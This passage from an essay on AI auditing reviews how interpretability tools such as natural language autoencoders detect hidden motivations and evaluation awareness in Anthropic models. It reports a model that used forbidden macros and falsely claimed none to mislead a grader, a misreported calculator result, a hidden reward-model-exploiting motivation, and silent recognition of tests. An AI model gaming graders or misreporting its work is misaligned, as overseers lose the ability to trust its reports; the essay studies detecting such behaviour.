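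Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a middle layer's activations would affect what comes later, averages these estimates over many passages, and uses the result to read out the concepts the model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy estimates and filters out spurious words. Because the lens applies one fixed calculation at each layer, its readouts are less open to fabrication than a language model's explanations. But, as Chalmers points out, finding a concept in a model's activations does not show what the model intends.

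### The first game without the training data

The winning teams in the Marks game had access to both the model's internals and its training data. To separate the two, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an agent that could use the autoencoder and talk to the model but could not search the training data. They trained the autoencoder only on general text. Anthropic reports that the agent found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts. Without the autoencoder, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

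This is better evidence for internal access than the original game, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit would help if the attempts were independent. At a 12% success rate, ten attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88^10), compared with at most 26% at a 3% rate. But the auditor would then have to work out which of the ten reports to believe, when most of them would be wrong.

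The researchers also knew where to look, which an ordinary auditor would not. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint, and they read the activations there. The output of autoencoders that read a layer two thirds of the way through the model included some of the individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The scoring also suited internal evidence, because a report could win only by showing that the model knew its habits exploited the biases of reward models. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

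Training data was more useful than activations when the agent knew where to look. Agents that could search only the early training documents often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them further. Agents with all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misalignment to begin. Anthropic points out that in a real case the responsible data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible. An auditor would then need the activations more.

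### What internal evidence added to real audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its 2026 pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The most important finding was evidence of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the autoencoders' explanations indicated that it recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and below 1% on ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

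Nobody can check these figures against what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect its belief. When they made test prompts more realistic, measured awareness stayed the same or fell. Measured awareness also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. The measure therefore probably tracks awareness, but a figure of 16% doesn't mean the model recognised exactly 16% of the tests.

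The method can also miss what the model openly writes. In a scenario that tempted Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected any suspicion. The researchers had applied the tool to only 50 of the thousands of tokens in each response, so they usually missed the passage where the model stated its suspicion. Applying it to every token would have taken too much compute, because the tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation. It is impractical for transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens, and an agent can exceed that in a single task.

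In other cases, behaviour revealed the problem and internal evidence helped explain it. Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that forbade macros, then added a line to its program saying it had used none. Anyone who read the program could have caught the false statement. According to the explanations of its internal state, the model represented the line as a way to mislead a grader, which its written output never mentioned.

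Internal evidence can also make a suspicious act look less sinister. Researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 as though the calculator had returned it. Explanations of the model's internal activity suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model misreported the result. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this reading. The model still misreported the calculator's output, but apparently without planning to deceive anyone.

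Questions like these also arise after real incidents. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that his team at Anthropic has put significant effort into them. METR could not examine this after the Hugging Face intrusion because, as *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out, it could not query the main model involved. METR's 91-page report does not mention activations or interpretability. Henry fairly concludes that the incident is not evidence that reading internals fails, since nobody seems to have tried it.

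### How much researchers expect from internal evidence

Researchers who want more investment in internal methods mostly argue that they expect the alternatives to become less reliable. Lindsey worries that outputs and written reasoning will become less informative, and Barez and colleagues fear that deception may go undetected as models' capabilities grow faster than people's understanding of how they work. If they are right, internal evidence may become indispensable, even though behavioural tools currently perform better in AuditBench.

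Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful that interpretability methods will ever be reliable enough to rule out deception. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he recommends using them as one of several defences, because behavioural methods are also unreliable on their own. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to practical problems on which it could measure progress. They thought most existing techniques struggled with large models, long chains of thought and agents in complex environments. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence.

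Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The two teams therefore disagree less about today's tools than their starting points suggest. It remains uncertain how quickly behavioural evidence will deteriorate and whether internal methods will improve fast enough to replace it. Relying on internal methods too early would also be risky, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the dangers of interpretability research.
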